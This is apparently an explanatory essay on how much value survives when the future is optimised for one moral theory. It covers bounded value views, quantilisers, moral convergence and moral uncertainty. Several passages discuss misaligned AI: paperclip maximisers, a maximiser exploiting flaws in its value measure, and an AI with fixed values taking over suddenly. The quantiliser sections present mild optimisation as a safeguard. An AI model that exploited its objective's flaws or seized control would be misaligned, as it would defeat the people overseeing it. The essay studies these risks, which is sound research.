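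A view of this kind also needs a rule for combining goods with bads such as suffering. A separate rule applies the limit to each and then subtracts, while a joint rule subtracts the bads first and then applies the limit to the result. For a simple comparison, suppose that one common-sense utopia fits around each star and nothing better would. Let g be the amount of goods and b the amount of equally strong bads, both measured in star systems' worth. The separate rule gives a value of g/(1 + g) − b/(1 + b), and the joint rule gives n/(1 + |n|), where n = g − b.

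| Future | Linear | Bounded, separate | Bounded, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common-sense utopia | 10⁻²² | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One at every star in one galaxy | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 | 1 |
| Every reachable star, at 1% of the best value | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Every reachable star, one part in a million bad | 0.999998 | 0 | 1 |
| Every reachable star, 49% good and 51% bad | −0.02 | 0 | −1 |

(The 0s and 1s in the bounded columns are very close approximations.)

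The separate rule is easygoing about scale and efficiency but extremely fussy about bads. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that if humanity fills all 10²² stars, one part in 10²² of bads is enough to keep the future from being mostly great, because that is a whole star system of bads. The same fraction of the world's $400 trillion of wealth would be four millionths of a cent. They think the true threshold may be even lower, because a limit on how bad things can get would lead to the "cheap suffering" problem, as it does on the Saturation View.

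This result depends on humanity spreading to every star. If one part in a million is always bad, a civilisation of 1,000 star systems scores 0.998, one of a million systems scores 0.5, and one that fills the reachable universe scores almost nothing. People who hold this view would want a small civilisation, which could easily be mostly great by their standards.

They would also conflict sharply with linear utilitarians, although both value exactly the same things. The linear optimum would be worth almost nothing to them, and their own optimum of 1,000 star systems would be worth 10⁻¹⁹ of the maximum to a linear utilitarian. If designers could eliminate bads altogether, the conflict would disappear. On both views, a future with more good in it would then be better, so each view's optimum would use every star and achieve 100% of the maximum value on the other view, even though one view would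 be fussy and the other easygoing.

A higher limit gives a less demanding view. Suppose the curve reaches half its limit at 10¹⁵ star systems instead of one. A civilisation can then achieve half the possible value with 2,000 of the 20 billion galaxies. If it fills all of them, it can use resources at a ten-millionth of the best efficiency and still achieve half, or let one part in 100 million be bad and still achieve 91%. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider raising the limit, but they say this makes a view closer to linear and abandons the intuition that common-sense utopia is mostly great. It does abandon that intuition, since one common-sense utopia now scores only 10⁻¹⁵. But the objection about linearity applies only when the limit is so high that even the whole reachable universe wouldn't bring us near it. And someone who wants a limit to avoid fanaticism doesn't need to care how common-sense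 utopia scores.

### Counting goods and bads together

Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that a low limit combined with the joint rule gives an easygoing view. Their main objection to this view is that tiny changes to a future can greatly change its value. For example, if a million galaxies of bads exactly cancel a much larger amount of goods, the future has the same value as extinction, but adding one common-sense utopia around a single star makes it mostly great.

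That is a strange thing to believe about a finely balanced future, but in nearly every large future either the goods or the bads would outweigh the other by far more than one star system's worth. So under the joint rule, a future's value depends mostly on whether it is good on balance, and how easygoing the rule is depends on how likely that is.

Its implications for risk are more troubling. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, value has an upper limit but can fall very far, so that a worst feasible future scores −10,000 and common-sense utopia scores 0.8. If these were the only two possible outcomes of survival, a 1 in 12,000 chance of the worst future would be enough to make extinction preferable. A lower limit would avoid this, but it could make the view too willing to take risks. If the world were already very bad, the view could favour a coin toss between adding any amount of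 further suffering and adding enough good to offset the existing bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think it unlikely that an easygoing view is correct.

### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue for this conclusion using the earlier model, in which value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.02.

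Suppose a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so the average future scores (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. Three quarters of futures score below 0.034. A future at the 99.99th percentile scores about 0.64, and only 0.6% of futures reach half of that, so a view that valued futures this way would be fussy.

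Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this with a person whose life is going well in every way except for severe depression or chronic pain. Her life may be closer in wellbeing to a typical life than to the best lives. Wealth is also distributed roughly as we would expect if it were a product of many factors.

The result changes a great deal under other assumptions. In the table, a future counts as mostly great if it has at least half the value of the future at the 99.99th percentile.

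| How five factors combine | Average value | Chance of a mostly-great future |
|---|---|---|
| Product, independent factors | 0.03 | 0.6% |
| Product, all five factors always equal | 0.17 | 13% |
| Fifth root of the product, independent factors | 0.40 | 35% |
| Average, independent factors | 0.50 | 62% |

The second row is an extreme case of correlation between the factors. Some correlation is likely, because a wise and careful civilisation would probably do well on many factors, and a cruel or careless one would probably do badly on many. In the last row, the factors are substitutes, so more of one can make up for less of another.

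Under the rule in the third row, a future still scores zero if any factor is zero, and futures rank in the same order as under the plain product. But doubling every factor only doubles the value, whereas under the plain product it multiplies the value by 32. So we can't determine whether a view is fussy just from its belief that a single failure would ruin the future. We also need to know how much better a future becomes when everything in it improves a little, which we can't learn from the examples of depression and chronic pain.

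The number of factors also depends partly on how we describe the world. If we split happiness into intensity and duration and treat them as separate factors, the average product falls from 1/32 to 1/64, although the world is no different. One critic suggested that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have less than 10⁻²⁰ of the best value. This mainly shows how much the estimate depends on the number of factors, which nobody knows how to choose.

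The same critic called it a major mistake to let every factor range only from 0 to 1, because humanity could easily produce a future worse than nothing, for instance by spreading suffering wildlife across the universe. In reply to a similar complaint, Moorhouse said that he and MacAskill had left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, and that they didn't consider them unlikely or unimportant. If every factor could be negative, two bad factors would multiply to make a good future. It would make more sense to let one factor, such as the quality of experience, range from −1 to 1 while the rest stay positive. The average value would then be zero and half of all futures would be worse than extinction, and doing well on a factor such as size would make those futures even worse.

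## Whether agents would optimise that hard and whether reflection would bring them together

The losses worked out so far are mostly for cases where somebody adopts one theory and builds the future it ranks highest. Hardly anyone lives by a single theory now. The losses are relevant to actual futures only if the agents who control those futures would optimise this intensely, and would still disagree with one another after thinking carefully about what is valuable.

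### Would anyone maximise a single theory?

The usual reason for expecting intelligent agents to maximise something is that other agents work against their own interests. Someone whose choices fit no value function might pay to swap an apple for a banana and then pay to swap it back. A clever enough agent would notice and fix this, and would then act as if it were maximising one value function. Carlsmith doesn't think such arguments justify much confidence that nearly all sophisticated agents will act this way.

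He also thinks the standard example of a paperclip maximiser includes assumptions that are easy to miss. The maximiser values outcomes in proportion to the resources used, cares equally about all times, and always wants more copies of the same object. It also has only one aim, whereas humans value many things that interact in complicated ways. People also think they should follow rules, such as keeping promises and not killing, that aren't about outcomes and are hard to turn into a value function over whole futures.

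A hedonist who refuses to kill anyone would not turn an inhabited Earth into hedonium, but her rule would still allow her to convert empty galaxies.

Carlsmith imagines an agent whose values saturate, so that a small amount of resources gets it 99% of what it could want and it needs the galaxies only for the last 1%. Such an agent has little reason to risk a war for the galaxies. But if it gets them without a fight, it will use them for the last 1%, so most of the universe will still go to whichever of its aims is hardest to satisfy.

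Forethought applies the same reasoning to people, who might one day be millions or billions of times richer than we are. Once they have satisfied their other desires, they will spend the rest of their wealth on whatever they don't tire of. That could be doing good, but it could also be making thousands of blissful copies of themselves, collecting galaxies or building more and more shrines to themselves. Today's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Forethought takes this as weak evidence that greater wealth won't make people much more altruistic. So saturating values don't prevent people from intensely optimising most of the universe, though they may optimise it for something other than a moral theory.

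### How much intensity does it take?

Two agents with very different aims can disappoint each other without optimising intensely. An agent that wants paperclips, for example, will get very few from even a half-hearted attempt to make people happy. But Carlsmith thinks that agents with similar theories, such as hedonism and preference satisfaction, will do much the same things if they pursue them mildly or have limited options, and will diverge only when the optimisation is extreme enough. He regards it as an open question how extreme it must be for different pairs of theories.

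The answer depends partly on what "mild" means. Suppose it means settling for 99% of the best possible value. On the quarter-circle frontier of pleasure and knowledge, two theories 60 degrees apart each retain 50% of their best possible value at the other's optimum. A supporter of theory A who settles for 99% can move 8 degrees along the curve from A's optimum. Moving towards B's optimum raises B's share to 62%, while moving away lowers it to 37%. If A's supporter doesn't care which way she moves, B gains nothing on average.

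Mild optimisation helps much more when A's optimum is rare and very bad by B's standards. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a precise form of mild optimisation for such cases, called a *quantiliser*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a maximiser told to make money on the stock market, which takes no account of whether it causes a crash because its goal doesn't mention crashes.

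A quantiliser takes a value function A, a fraction q, and a *base distribution*, which gives how likely someone choosing in an ordinary way would be to pick each option. It ranks the options by A and keeps the top ones until their combined probability under the base distribution reaches q, say 1%. Then it picks one of them at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

A quantiliser can do well despite the spike in Cross and colleagues' proof. In the earlier example, B's value is the position on a line from 0 to 1, and A matches it nearly everywhere, but a maximiser of A picks a point in a spike 0.003 wide at position 0, where B's value is close to 0. A quantiliser with a uniform base distribution and a q of 10% picks at random from the best tenth of the line according to A. The spike makes up at most 3% of that tenth, and the rest lies above position 0.9, so the average value according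 to B is at least 0.92.

It also helps in the heavy-tailed example with a million candidate futures, where A's score is B's score plus a bonus that is nearly always tiny but occasionally huge.

| How A's supporter chooses | Average score according to A | Average score according to B |
|---|---|---|
| The best candidate | over 10 | 0.4 |
| At random from the top 1% | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| At random from all candidates | 0.15 | 0 |

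B's best candidate scores about 4.86, so B's share of that maximum rises from 8% to 54% when A's supporter picks from the top 1% instead of maximising. The supporter gives up roughly three quarters of what she could have had by maximising.

A quantiliser that chooses from the top fraction q also guarantees that no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is under ordinary choices. If ordinary choices have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a future that B considers a catastrophe, a quantiliser with a q of 1% has at most a one-in-ten-million chance of producing it. The designer doesn't need to know anything about B, so the same limit applies for every theory.

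But the guarantee is useful only if the base distribution is good. If the options are random arrangements of matter, even the best 1% are worthless. Most plans that people would ordinarily make are probably tolerable, but nobody has experience of planning how to use a galaxy.

Quantilising can also lose almost all of the possible value for anyone who thinks the best uses of matter are rare. Suppose hedonium is worth 1,000 to a hedonist, everything else is worth about 1, and one option in a million in the base distribution is hedonium. A quantiliser with a q of 1% would choose hedonium one time in 10,000, so the hedonist would expect about 0.1% of the possible value. *explained simply quantilizers* notes that someone who can tolerate more risk can lower q to make the system more effective. To get hedonium reliably, the hedonist would need to lower q to about one in a million, and she would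 then be maximising.

One critic says that a quantiliser is roughly equivalent to a perfect maximiser limited to plans it can describe in log₂(1/q) bits of information. When q is 1%, that is fewer than 7 bits, while singling out one option in a million takes about 20. This limit makes a quantiliser both safe and weak. Carlsmith asks why anyone would want a less optimised future, since that sounds like a worse one. A hedonist who is certain of her theory has no reason to use a quantiliser, but one who suspects her value function is mistaken might.

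### Futures with many agents

Perhaps nobody will ever control the whole future. Carlsmith asks whether someone should be more hopeful about a future run by many agents with different values if none of them has exactly her own. One argument that she shouldn't be is that agents who can make binding agreements might merge their aims and act as one. Another is that they might divide the universe and each optimise their own part, filling it with several things she doesn't value, such as paperclips, staples and thumb-tacks, instead of just one.

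Suppose 100 agents get equal shares of the universe, and only one of them holds theory B, which assigns no value to what the others build. If value under B is linear in resources, the outcome achieves 1% of the possible value according to B. A lottery that gave everything to one agent, with equal chances for each, would have the same expected value, so dividing the universe reduces the risk without improving the average result.

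If B is a bounded view, division can be far better than the lottery. Suppose g galaxies put to their best use give B a share g/(1 + g) of the possible value, so that one galaxy gives half. A hundredth of the reachable galaxies, which is 200 million, then gives B almost all the possible value. In both cases, bargaining might improve on a simple division.

Many people feel that a balance of power would help even someone whose values nobody else holds, but Carlsmith can't find a convincing explanation. One possibility is that rivals prevent each other from gaining the last few per cent of value, but an agent with rivals still does the best it can with the options it has. A reader suggested that people who depend on each other have reasons to reward helpfulness and fairness, and that many viewpoints make it less likely that everyone will overlook something important. That describes the present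 world fairly well, though it would apply less to agents who each had a galaxy to themselves and needed nothing from anyone.

Forethought points out that with many agents, something like evolution might determine the outcome without anyone choosing it, as the groups that grow fastest take up more and more of the universe. Selection might favour patient people, because they save more and their wealth grows. But patience is compatible with almost any aim, including selfish ones, and the most important decisions might come too early for selection to matter.

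Even if nobody aims at value, the future could still contain a great deal of it as a by-product, since almost any plan requires knowledge and engineering. Forethought compares Alice, who wants to own as many books as possible, with Bob, who buys books because he likes to be well read. Both will own books, but Alice will own many more. Similarly, if a theory values knowledge for itself, such a future would probably contain some knowledge, but far less than the best future according to that theory.

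### What kind of difference?

Katja Grace questions whether realistic mistakes about value resemble those in Yudkowsky's examples, which leave out an entire component of value. She compares such an omission to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on photographs makes imperfect faces, but it includes the nostrils. Grace expects a system that learned about human flourishing from many examples to make similarly mild errors. Even a written description might be quite close if a hundred people spent a hundred years on it.

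The comparison is reassuring if the system produces a *typical* face. It is less reassuring if the system searches for the image that scores highest on its own measure of facelikeness, because that image may score highest because of a flaw in the measure. One of Grace's readers objected that any maximiser would find such flaws in its model of human morality. The spike in Cross and colleagues' proof is such a flaw, and a quantiliser does well there because it acts more like a system that produces typical faces.

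Grace's point is also less reassuring about moral theories than about machines, because moral theories leave things out on purpose. A hedonist, for example, thinks friendship matters only because of the pleasure it brings, and she would still think so after a hundred years of refining her theory. The losses were small for pairs of theories that differ more mildly, such as two hedonists who disagree slightly about how to weigh calm against excitement, or a total utilitarian and someone with a very low critical level.

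Grace adds that the argument for fragility assumes an AI system with fixed values takes over suddenly. If AI systems gain influence gradually, people can keep correcting them, and the outcome depends on whether the corrections keep up. She points out that many corporations and political processes already don't quite serve human values, and that law and social pressure restrain them. The result might be a wonderful world that falls short of the best one imaginable.

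Alex Turner, another AI researcher, replied that Grace and her readers were partly talking past each other. He treats fragility as sensitivity, meaning how much the value of the outcome changes when something else changes. The question "is value fragile?" therefore has no answer until we say what changes and what stays fixed. For example, how much a mistake in the value function matters for a maximiser is a separate question from how much the same mistake matters for a quantiliser.

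Turner also found a gap in Yudkowsky's argument. If nothing steers the future towards human values, it won't be optimised for them. But to conclude that it will contain almost nothing of worth, Yudkowsky needs a further premise, such as that even a decent future requires resources that most other aims would use up.

Another researcher suggested leaving the method of optimisation out of the definition and asking only which changes to a value function do serious damage. Suppose that close to B's optimum, B's value is

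1 − 100x² − 0.01y²

where x and y are how far the future is from the optimum in two respects. A theory whose optimum is 0.1 away in the x direction loses all of the value according to B. A theory whose optimum is 0.1 away in the y direction loses one part in 10,000. Both differences are "slight" if we measure only distance, and whether B's value is fragile depends on which of them people are likely to have. Yudkowsky could then be right about deleting boredom, and Grace right about imperfect learning.

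### The case for convergence

None of these differences would matter if careful thought eventually led everyone to the same theory, a possibility Forethought takes seriously. Many apparent moral disagreements are about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Others come from reasoning mistakes that people would admit if someone pointed them out. Advanced AI could help with both. It could also let each person run billions of simulations of what she would think after millions of years of reflection from different starting points.

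History is also somewhat encouraging. Over the last few centuries, much of the world has come to reject slavery and accept democracy and equal rights for women. Even most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago.

Forethought doesn't think this progress shows much about where reflection leads. Our own values come from the same history, so we would probably approve of that history wherever it had led. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic. Progress also looks less steady when judged by a particular moral theory. A total utilitarian might regret that American families became smaller, because if women had kept having at least four children each, the country would now have more than a billion people, many of them with good lives. Anyone who cares about animals has to count factory farming against this progress,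 since factory farms didn't exist in 1900 and more than 70 billion land animals were slaughtered in them in 2025.

Much past moral progress also happened because mistreated people protested. But disagreements between moral theories about the far future often concern beings who can't protest. People who will never exist can't complain, and designers could make digital minds that never object.

### Why present agreement may not last

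People agree about so much today partly because health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. Another reason Forethought gives for not expecting this agreement to last is that people have strong incentives to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government put intense pressure on it to stop. In 1890, the Church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Agreement produced by such pressure may disappear when the pressure does.

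The other reason is that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who set off from the same place in directions one degree apart will be about 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres, but nearly two miles apart after 100 miles. This comparison assumes that nothing pulls them back together, which is the point in dispute. Still, it explains why the closeness of people's moral views now is poor evidence of where those views will end up. Future people might also reflect in very different ways, because some may stay human while others upload and redesign their own minds, and they may get advice from differently trained AI systems.

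People may not want to follow the results of their reflection. Someone buying their partner a birthday present might suspect that, after years of earnest thought, they would no longer see any justification for favouring their partner over a stranger. They would probably buy the present anyway. Forethought expects many people to use AI advisers the way politicians use human ones, choosing advisers who share their outlook and asking them how to put it into practice.

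### What realism and antirealism predict

According to *moral realism*, some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If this is right, clever people are more likely to come to believe the same moral theory, but Forethought argues that their behaviour may not change. The true theory would probably seem strange or even alien to most people. If moral beliefs motivate us automatically, people might avoid learning what the theory is, much as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. If moral beliefs don't motivate us in this way, people might learn the truth and ignore it, much as others accept that they should give more but don't.

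Tyler John, who proposed the Moral Power Laws hypothesis, points out that the prediction depends on the kind of realism. Some realists think moral facts are not physical and have no causal influence, so nothing draws people towards them. Others think moral facts are natural and that we detect them through a sense such as empathy, so our descendants will find them only if they share that sense. Kantian constructivists think reasoning itself commits us to certain moral conclusions, but this may hold only for minds that reason in the right way.

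Hedonists would have a clearer reason to expect agreement if a certain form of realism were true, on which goodness is a quality of some experiences and anyone who has such an experience tends to notice that it is good. People might then converge on the same kind of hedonium by trying different experiences. Forethought sees some merit in this view but warns against being confident in it. The best experiences might also be impossible for us to try, just as a bat couldn't find out what being human is like while remaining a bat.

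If antirealism is true, there are no such facts to converge on. On the simplest version, one future is better than another from your point of view if you prefer it. On a more sophisticated version, it is better if you would prefer it after an ideal process of reflection. But if each person's ideal process depends on how she would like to reflect, people have to settle many questions without a shared answer, including how much to trust their first intuitions, how much to value simplicity, and how far to let reflection take them from their present values.

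Forethought thinks even two antirealists who both became classical utilitarians would probably disagree about the best future. They would still face the questions that divide hedonists today, and would have to choose between a vast number of possible experiences. Shared human preferences wouldn't settle these questions, because evolution gave us no preferences about experiences nobody has ever had. Forethought compares the two agreeing to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

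But the two utilitarians don't need to agree on the best use of matter. Each only needs to find the other's choice nearly as good as her own, and reflection could bring their theories that close without making them identical. The argument therefore depends on the claim that the best uses of matter are far better than the next best, and the evidence for that is weak.

John describes another reply for antirealists. If morality comes from what we care about, and we are creatures of Earth, perhaps we don't care which exotic future we get. Someone might learn everything about hedonium and its close variants, hear every argument, and still not prefer any one of these futures. He thinks this is a good objection to his own view, but he doesn't know whether it is true. His own opinions about exotic questions have changed. For instance, he now thinks all insect life together is intrinsically more valuable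 than the human species, though he can't say whether he discovered what he cares about or talked himself into it.

This reply's implications for the retained share depend on what "not caring" means. If someone considers all the variants equally good, she loses nothing when someone else chooses. If she considers them equally worthless, she has an easygoing or Earth-centred view and would lose a great deal in any of them. If her values don't rank the variants at all, they are incomparable and the retained share is undefined.

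Forethought finds both broad convergence and almost no convergence more plausible than the common expectation that humans will converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. If human nature is too vague to single out one narrow target, something else in the world must lead humans to it, such as the quality of the experiences or the strength of the arguments, and that would tend to lead other minds there too.

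Forethought also argues that we should act mainly as if broad convergence is possible. If people's views don't converge, someone with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would still add only about a millionth of what she could achieve by controlling everything. If there is broad convergence, she can probably add more than that by reducing the risk of extinction or improving society.

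### Are humans as dangerous to each other's values?

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith draws an awkward conclusion from the general argument for fragility. If small differences in values ruin an optimised future, and human values differ, then each of us should see nearly everyone else's ideal universe as almost worthless, just as writers on AI risk see a universe of paperclips.

He tests this against the reasons those writers give for expecting AI systems to go wrong. Nate Soares of MIRI predicts that the first human-level AI minds will be a tangle of makeshift parts, and that their final goals will depend on exactly how they resolve their inner conflicts. Yudkowsky adds that failed predictions correct false beliefs, but nothing similar corrects a coherent set of values. Carlsmith asks which part of this doesn't apply to humans. Humans do have similar bodies, genes and brain structures,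 so their starting points are closer together. But nobody has shown how close they need to be for reflection to bring people together.

Self-interest makes the problem worse. If Bob and Sally are both complete egoists, their value functions are identical except for the name of the person who benefits, yet neither has any reason to want the other's ideal universe.

The same reasoning applies to your future self. Your values might change slightly if you read a book or fall in love, so it would follow that you could safely trust only your present self with the universe.

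Carlsmith does not endorse this conclusion, and he says it isn't Yudkowsky's view. He thinks its assumptions are questionable in many ways, and that a great many humans would create something far better than paperclips. He is also wary of judging people by the universe they would build if they had unlimited power. People with different values have been able to live together partly because none of them could impose their values on everyone else, so he thinks part of the danger comes from unbalanced power. But he doesn't think a balance of power is enough, because some of the agents who share power must also care about what is good.

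The comparison can also count as evidence against fragility. If people's ideal futures would be good by one another's standards, the argument that slight differences are always ruinous must be flawed, and Carlsmith suggests that the flaw might also give us clues about AI systems. One reader offered population growth as a counterexample. Every birth adds someone with different values and reduces everyone else's share of power, yet few people think a world of 800 million would be better for them than a world of 8 billion. This shows that people with different values can benefit from one another while they trade and live under common laws, but it is much weaker evidence about what any one of them would do alone with a galaxy.

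## Moral uncertainty, trade and division of resources between theories

The largest losses described so far occur when one person who is certain of her moral theory controls the whole future. More of the value might survive if she had doubts, or if she had to share the universe with people who hold other theories.

### Acting on more than one theory

The best-known method for acting on moral doubts is *maximising expected choiceworthiness*, to which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) devote a chapter of their book *Moral Uncertainty*. An option's choiceworthiness is how good it is according to a theory, and a person's credence in a theory is how likely she thinks it is to be right. With credences p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected choiceworthiness of an option x is

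p₁ × V₁(x) + p₂ × V₂(x) + …

where V₁(x) is the value of x according to the first theory. The method is to pick the option with the highest total, just as someone unsure about the weather might weigh up whether to take an umbrella.

Suppose a woman is 95% sure of hedonism and gives the other 5% to the preference view. She is choosing between the plain bliss mind, which yields 100 units of pleasure and 1 of satisfaction, and the shared design, which yields 95 of each. Assume that a unit of satisfaction matters as much if the preference view is right as a unit of pleasure does if hedonism is right. The plain bliss mind then scores 95.05 and the shared design 95, so she chooses the plain bliss mind. If she were only 94% sure of hedonism, the scores would be 94.06 and 95, and she would choose the shared design. This one-point drop in her confidence raises the preference theorist's retained share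 from 1% to 95%.

One philosopher who favours objective-list views thinks real hedonists appreciate how uncertain ethics is, and so probably wouldn't replace rich, happy lives with a bland universe of hedonium. If so, hedonism's optimum is a poor guide to what hedonists would build.

But doubt helps only if some option does well on both theories. If the only alternative to the plain bliss mind is the goal-achieving mind, which yields 1 unit of pleasure and 100 of satisfaction, someone who is 51% sure of hedonism will fill the universe with bliss minds. If she is exactly 50% sure, she will be indifferent between the two designs and every mixture of them, because each has an expected score of 50.5.

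Moral uncertainty can also change how much weight to give suffering. Suppose someone is 95% confident that suffering counts the same as happiness and has 5% credence that it counts 100 times as much. If happiness has the same value either way, the expected weight of suffering is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100, or 5.95. In the earlier example, painless minds were the better choice if suffering had a weight above 5, so this person would choose them despite being 95% sure that the weight is 1. MacAskill estimates in draft work that moral uncertainty should lead us to give bads about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods.

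### Why the theories need a common scale

These calculations assumed that we can compare units across theories. If a unit of satisfaction matters ten times as much as a unit of pleasure, the woman should choose the shared design unless she is more than 99.5% sure of hedonism. If it matters a tenth as much, she should choose the plain design if she is more than 65% sure of hedonism. Neither theory determines which ratio she should use. We can use gambles to measure how much better one future is than another according to hedonism, but not to compare a hedonist's units with a preference theorist's.

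Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the problem with three utilitarian views and a credence of one third in each.

| | Linear | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

The average value of common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3, or about 0.533. Someone with these credences should therefore prefer it to a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction, unless the chance of the best future is above 53.3%.

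This average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this arbitrary and consider several other assumptions. *Range normalisation* makes the gap between the worst and best feasible futures equally important on every view. *Variance normalisation* does the same for the gap between an average outcome and one a standard deviation better, given some probability distribution over outcomes.

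They also suggest comparing the views in pairs. The linear view and the view bounded only above both count suffering in proportion to its amount, so they plausibly agree about how bad the worst future is. If the worst future is worth −10,000 on both, then on the linear view the best future is worth 10,000 and common-sense utopia is worth 1. The two bounded views plausibly agree about the value of good futures, so the best future is still worth 1 on each.

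To test these methods, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options. A safety-focused option has a 5% chance of eutopia (their word for a near-best future), a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. An upside-focused option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The averages below assume that eutopia and dystopia are the best and worst feasible futures, and are rescaled so that the best future is worth 1.

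| Method | Common-sense utopia | Worst future | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gap from extinction to best | 0.533 | −3,334 | 0.53 | −333 |
| Same gap from worst to best (range) | 0.40 | −2 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Pairwise comparison | 0.0003 | −2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Every row uses the same credences and the same ranking of the futures on each view. With the first method, the −10,000 on one view outweighs everything else, so the upside-focused option looks far worse than extinction. Range normalisation shrinks that number to about −1, which reverses the choice. With pairwise comparison, the linear view's 10,000 makes common-sense utopia almost irrelevant.

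Moorhouse and MacAskill find that variance normalisation makes the two options nearly equal, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead. This result depends on which outcomes we consider likely. If the four futures in the first table were equally likely, the upside-focused option would be ahead by 0.51 to 0.39.

A retained share sets each theory's optimum at 1 and an empty future at 0, so averaging retained shares across theories amounts to using the first method. Retained shares can therefore show how much one theory's supporters lose when the future is optimised for another, but someone unsure which theory is right can't simply average them to decide what to do.

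Moorhouse and MacAskill reject any method that sets a theory's scale of value by the best or worst feasible future, because such a scale depends on the size of the universe. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we can affect is over a billion times larger than people had thought. If the best feasible future is always worth 1, that discovery would have made a benefit of fixed size a billion times less valuable on a linear view. Someone unsure whether value is linear or bounded should then have almost ignored the linear view in ordinary decisions, which seems absurd.

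They prefer the variance and pairwise methods, both of which make the gap between extinction and the best future larger on the linear view than on the bounded ones. They tentatively conclude that a morally uncertain person should be fussy too, at least when choosing between options that are all better than extinction. They also mention a possible reply, which is that before learning how large the universe is, someone with a linear view would want her influence concentrated in the possible worlds where she could create the most value, perhaps without limit. She might then have very little influence in ours.

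### When a small credence decides

Disagreement about population size is a clear case where far more is at stake on one theory than on another. Greaves and Ord (2017) argue in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that any honest inquirer should be unsure which theory of population is right, because impossibility theorems such as Arrhenius's show that every theory has counterintuitive implications. They also show that this doubt needn't leave her undecided. As the number of lives at stake grows, maximising expected value pushes her towards the option that is best according to total and critical-level views, even if she thinks those views are probably false.

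We can see why in the logarithmic model with a million units of resources. The total view's optimum has 367,879 beings, each with a welfare of 1, and the average view's optimum has one being with a welfare of 13.8. Suppose the two views give the same value to any universe with only one being. Someone with a credence of 1% in the total view and 99% in the average view gives the large population an expected value of 3,680 and the single being 13.8. She would still choose the large population if her credence in the total view were about 1 in 29,000. With a billion times more resources, a credence of about 1 in 11 trillion would be enough.

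A different common scale can raise the amount of resources needed for this result, but cannot prevent it. Suppose the two views instead agree about how good it is to give 10 billion people one more unit of welfare each. A unit of average welfare is then worth 10 billion units of total welfare, and with a million units of resources the average view determines the choice. With a billion times more resources, a 1% credence in the total view is again enough to favour the large population.

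Greaves and Ord's result doesn't settle the dispute between the total view and critical-level views, because the stakes on both grow with the number of lives. Someone who divides her credence equally between the total view and a view with a critical level of 2 should act as if the critical level were 1, provided a unit of welfare matters equally on both. In the logarithmic model, she would give every being a welfare of 2. That universe has 74% of the best possible value on the total view and zero value on the critical-level view, whereas the universe a committed total utilitarian would create has −739% of the best possible value on the critical-level view.

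Critics call it *fanaticism* when a theory with very low credence determines a decision because the values it assigns are so large. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that has time to deal with only one of two rooms. The left room has an even chance of containing four people, and the right room certainly contains one. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory that scores going left −1 and going right −2, and 1% credence in a theory of strict duties that scores them −10,000 and −1,000. The expected scores are −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right, which is the better option only under the theory with 1% credence.

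Szabo and colleagues prove that, by their definition, maximising expected choiceworthiness is as fanatical as a method can be. They propose replacing the average with a median weighted by credence, or with an average that leaves out extreme scores. They prove that the median, which would send the robot left, isn't fanatical at all.

The median has a serious drawback when there are only two theories, because it follows whichever has a credence above 50%. Someone who is 51% sure of hedonism and 49% sure of the preference view would choose the plain bliss mind over the shared design, giving up 94 units of satisfaction to gain 5 of pleasure. Any method that ignores enormous stakes will also do so when the stakes are real. Nobody has found a rule that avoids both problems, so moral doubt makes people less likely to build one theory's optimum but doesn't settle what they should build instead.

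### Splitting the universe and mixing designs

Now suppose the hedonist and the preference theorist are two people, each certain of her own theory and in control of half the universe. If the hedonist builds bliss minds and the preference theorist builds goal-achieving minds, each gets half of 100 plus half of 1, or 50.5% of the best possible value.

A single mixed design used everywhere would be better for both of them only if it scored above 50.5 on each theory. The shared design scores 95 on each. Neither would build it if she controlled everything, but both would gain by agreeing to build it. Forethought calls such designs *hybrid goods* and gives the example of a society that is both very blissful and very wise, as a compromise between people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom.

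A mixed design can also be useful when it scores below 50.5 on one theory. If a mind yields 30 units of pleasure and 80 of satisfaction, the hedonist won't want it everywhere, but if the hedonist and the preference theorist agree to use it for 70% of resources and bliss minds for the other 30%, the two of them get 51% and 56% respectively. Any design whose two scores add up to more than 101 can improve on an equal split in this way.

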